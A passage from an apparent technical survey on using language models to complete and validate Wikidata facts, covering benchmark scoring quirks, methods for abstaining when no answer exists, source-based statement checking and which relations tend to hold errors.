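For areas and capacities, an answer counts as right if it is within 5 percent of the reference. Much of the improvement probably comes from using models at least three times as large. Some may also come from better data. The page for the new edition by AKBC (2026), the workshop that hosts it, mentions a clean-up that corrected the units of some areas and accepted more alternative names.

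Models are nearly always right about which countries share a border, because there are few countries and a lot of text about them. Bui and colleagues found that models often confused a venue with a larger one of a similar name in the same city. Awards can have hundreds of winners, and the score for them is unreliable because it is based on only ten awards.

The city-of-death scores are inflated. About 40 percent of the people in that part of the test are still alive, so a system that always returned an empty list would score around 0.4. Precision in this challenge is also easy to misread, because an empty list counts as fully precise. One 2025 entry hardly ever gave an area, and scored 0.98 on precision but 0.03 on recall.

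### Knowing when there is no answer

Both 2026 teams improved their results a lot by making their systems better at returning nothing when no answer exists. Bui and colleagues had the model decide whether an answer exists before giving one, for example by checking whether a company is private. Without this step, their score on the validation set (a practice set with known answers) fell from 0.76 to 0.57 for stock exchanges and from 0.50 to 0.36 for city of death.

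Khalil and Mourad had the model answer repeatedly and kept an answer only if it appeared often enough. They used the training examples to set a separate threshold for each relation. For city of death, the model answered 128 times, and the system kept a city only if at least 40 percent of the answers named it. A threshold can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as naming a city of death for someone who is alive, so they added a separate test. The model completed the sentence "As of 1 July 2026, this person is…" 16 times, and the system returned an empty list if the model answered "alive" every time. This raised the city-of-death score by 0.03.

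Khalil and Mourad also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and hold a conversation, can make facts harder to retrieve. Companies usually release a model after this step. The version from before it, the base model, only continues text, so they gave the base version of Gemma 3 27B unfinished sentences, such as "The total area of Vygozero is", after a few completed examples. It scored 0.68 overall, while their best system for the instruction-tuned version, used as a chatbot, scored 0.57.

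In a smaller trial on 100 areas, repeated attempts produced the right answer at least once for 95 percent of questions with the base model and 69 percent with the tuned one. With the same system and prompts, tuning lowered the score by 0.085 points for both Gemma 3 models tested and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, but did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B.

Borders are mutual, so if the data lists Senegal as a neighbour of The Gambia, a program can add The Gambia to Senegal's list without a language model. On the validation set, this rule produced 47 neighbours, of which 46 were correct.

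The organisers draw their questions from Wikidata and correct them by hand, so the challenge still measures recall of facts that people have recorded, although about half of the subjects in 2025 were obscure. The limit on model size excludes the strongest models, which would probably score higher. Finding out how many of Wikidata's gaps a current model could fill would require repeating the last step of Veseli's study, in which people check answers to questions that Wikidata leaves open.

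### Checking statements that are already there

A model can check a statement from memory or against a text. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, chose texts, and told the model not to use anything it had learned in training. Their program works like this:

1. It lists the Wikidata statements about a subject that should have a reference but don't. For Václav Havel, the Czech president and playwright, there were 53.
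2. It searches Google for the words of the statement, leaving out Wikipedia, and opens the top five results.
3. It gives the model (Llama 3 70B) one paragraph at a time, with three options: the paragraph directly proves the statement, contains some indication that it is true, or doesn't support it.
4. It accepts only direct proof, and saves the paragraph as evidence.

The program found a page that names Havel as a previous winner of the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. It also confirmed that he won the Concordia Prize, a statement the same model wrongly rejected when it relied on memory alone.

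The evidence for the Concordia Prize came from a page about Havel's birth chart on an astrology website. Its list of his awards looks copied from his Wikidata entry. If so, the program used Wikidata's data to confirm a Wikidata statement. Excluding Wikipedia as a source doesn't prevent this, so a person still has to judge whether the source is reliable.

Adam and Kliegr measured accuracy on 1,719 true and 1,719 false biomedical statements, using extracts from research papers as the texts. Of the statements the model accepted, 88 percent were true, but it accepted only 44 percent of the true statements. They conclude that the method needs human oversight.

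These figures imply that the model accepted about 6 percent of the false statements. From such rates it is possible to work out how useful a checker would be for finding errors. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 statements are wrong, and that people then review every statement that the checker doesn't accept:

| Checker | Accepts true statements | Accepts false statements | Left for people to review | Wrong ones among them |
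|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, from memory (DBpedia facts) | 52% | 18% | 497 | 41 (8%) |
| Llama 3 70B, with extracts (biomedical facts) | 44% | 6% | 579 | 47 (8%) |
| Gemma 4 26B, with saved web pages (Wikipedia facts) | 91.5% | 2.2% | 130 | 49 (38%) |

The DeepSeek rates come from the DBpedia study by Marchesin and colleagues, and the Gemma rates from Giordano and Razniewski's test of their judge. Five percent of statements picked at random would be wrong, so the first two checkers save reviewers very little work. The checkers are more useful for confirming true statements than for finding wrong ones. More than 99 percent of the statements that Llama accepted would be true, and each would come with a paragraph that an editor could cite.

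The Gemma judge would do much better. However, its test was easier than real error-checking, because the true statements came from the saved pages and the false ones had objects from unrelated entities. Even at these rates, running it over Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements would leave about 200 million for people to review.

A model that checks facts from memory has particular trouble with obscure subjects. *CREATE* (2026), a test of creative reasoning, used gpt-oss-120b to judge triples and compared its judgments with human labels for 346 of them. The model's most common mistakes involved little-known entities. For example, it rejected a correct triple about the musician Rick McPhail because it found no verifiable record that he exists.

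*SWORD* (2026) reports that models are inconsistent across languages in rejecting errors. It turned 500 Wikidata triples, along with false versions of them, into sentences in eight languages. It treated a changed triple as false if Wikidata did not contain it, so a few of the "errors" may be true facts that Wikidata lacks.

### Where to look for errors

Checking only the statements most likely to be wrong would make the job much smaller. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure Wikidata facts to test language models, compared about 120 of them with the web. The share that passed varied a great deal between relations:

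| Relation | Passed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | – |
| Year founded | about 95% | – |
| Founder | 75% | an organisation in place of a person |
| Sculptor | about 70% | the foundry that cast the bronze |
| Screenwriter | 50% | the author of the story, not the script |
| Headquarters | 25% | out of date |

Each figure rests on only a dozen or so deliberately obscure facts, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of Wikidata as a whole. But they suggest starting the search for errors with relations whose values change or whose meaning editors interpret differently. Adam and Kliegr point to another group, the more than a million statements that have several values for one relation and lack a qualifier that Wikidata requires.

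A model that works from memory is poorly suited to correcting out-of-date headquarters locations in Wikidata, because its information may be just as old. A model that searches the web can find the new address and the page announcing the move, which an editor needs for the reference.
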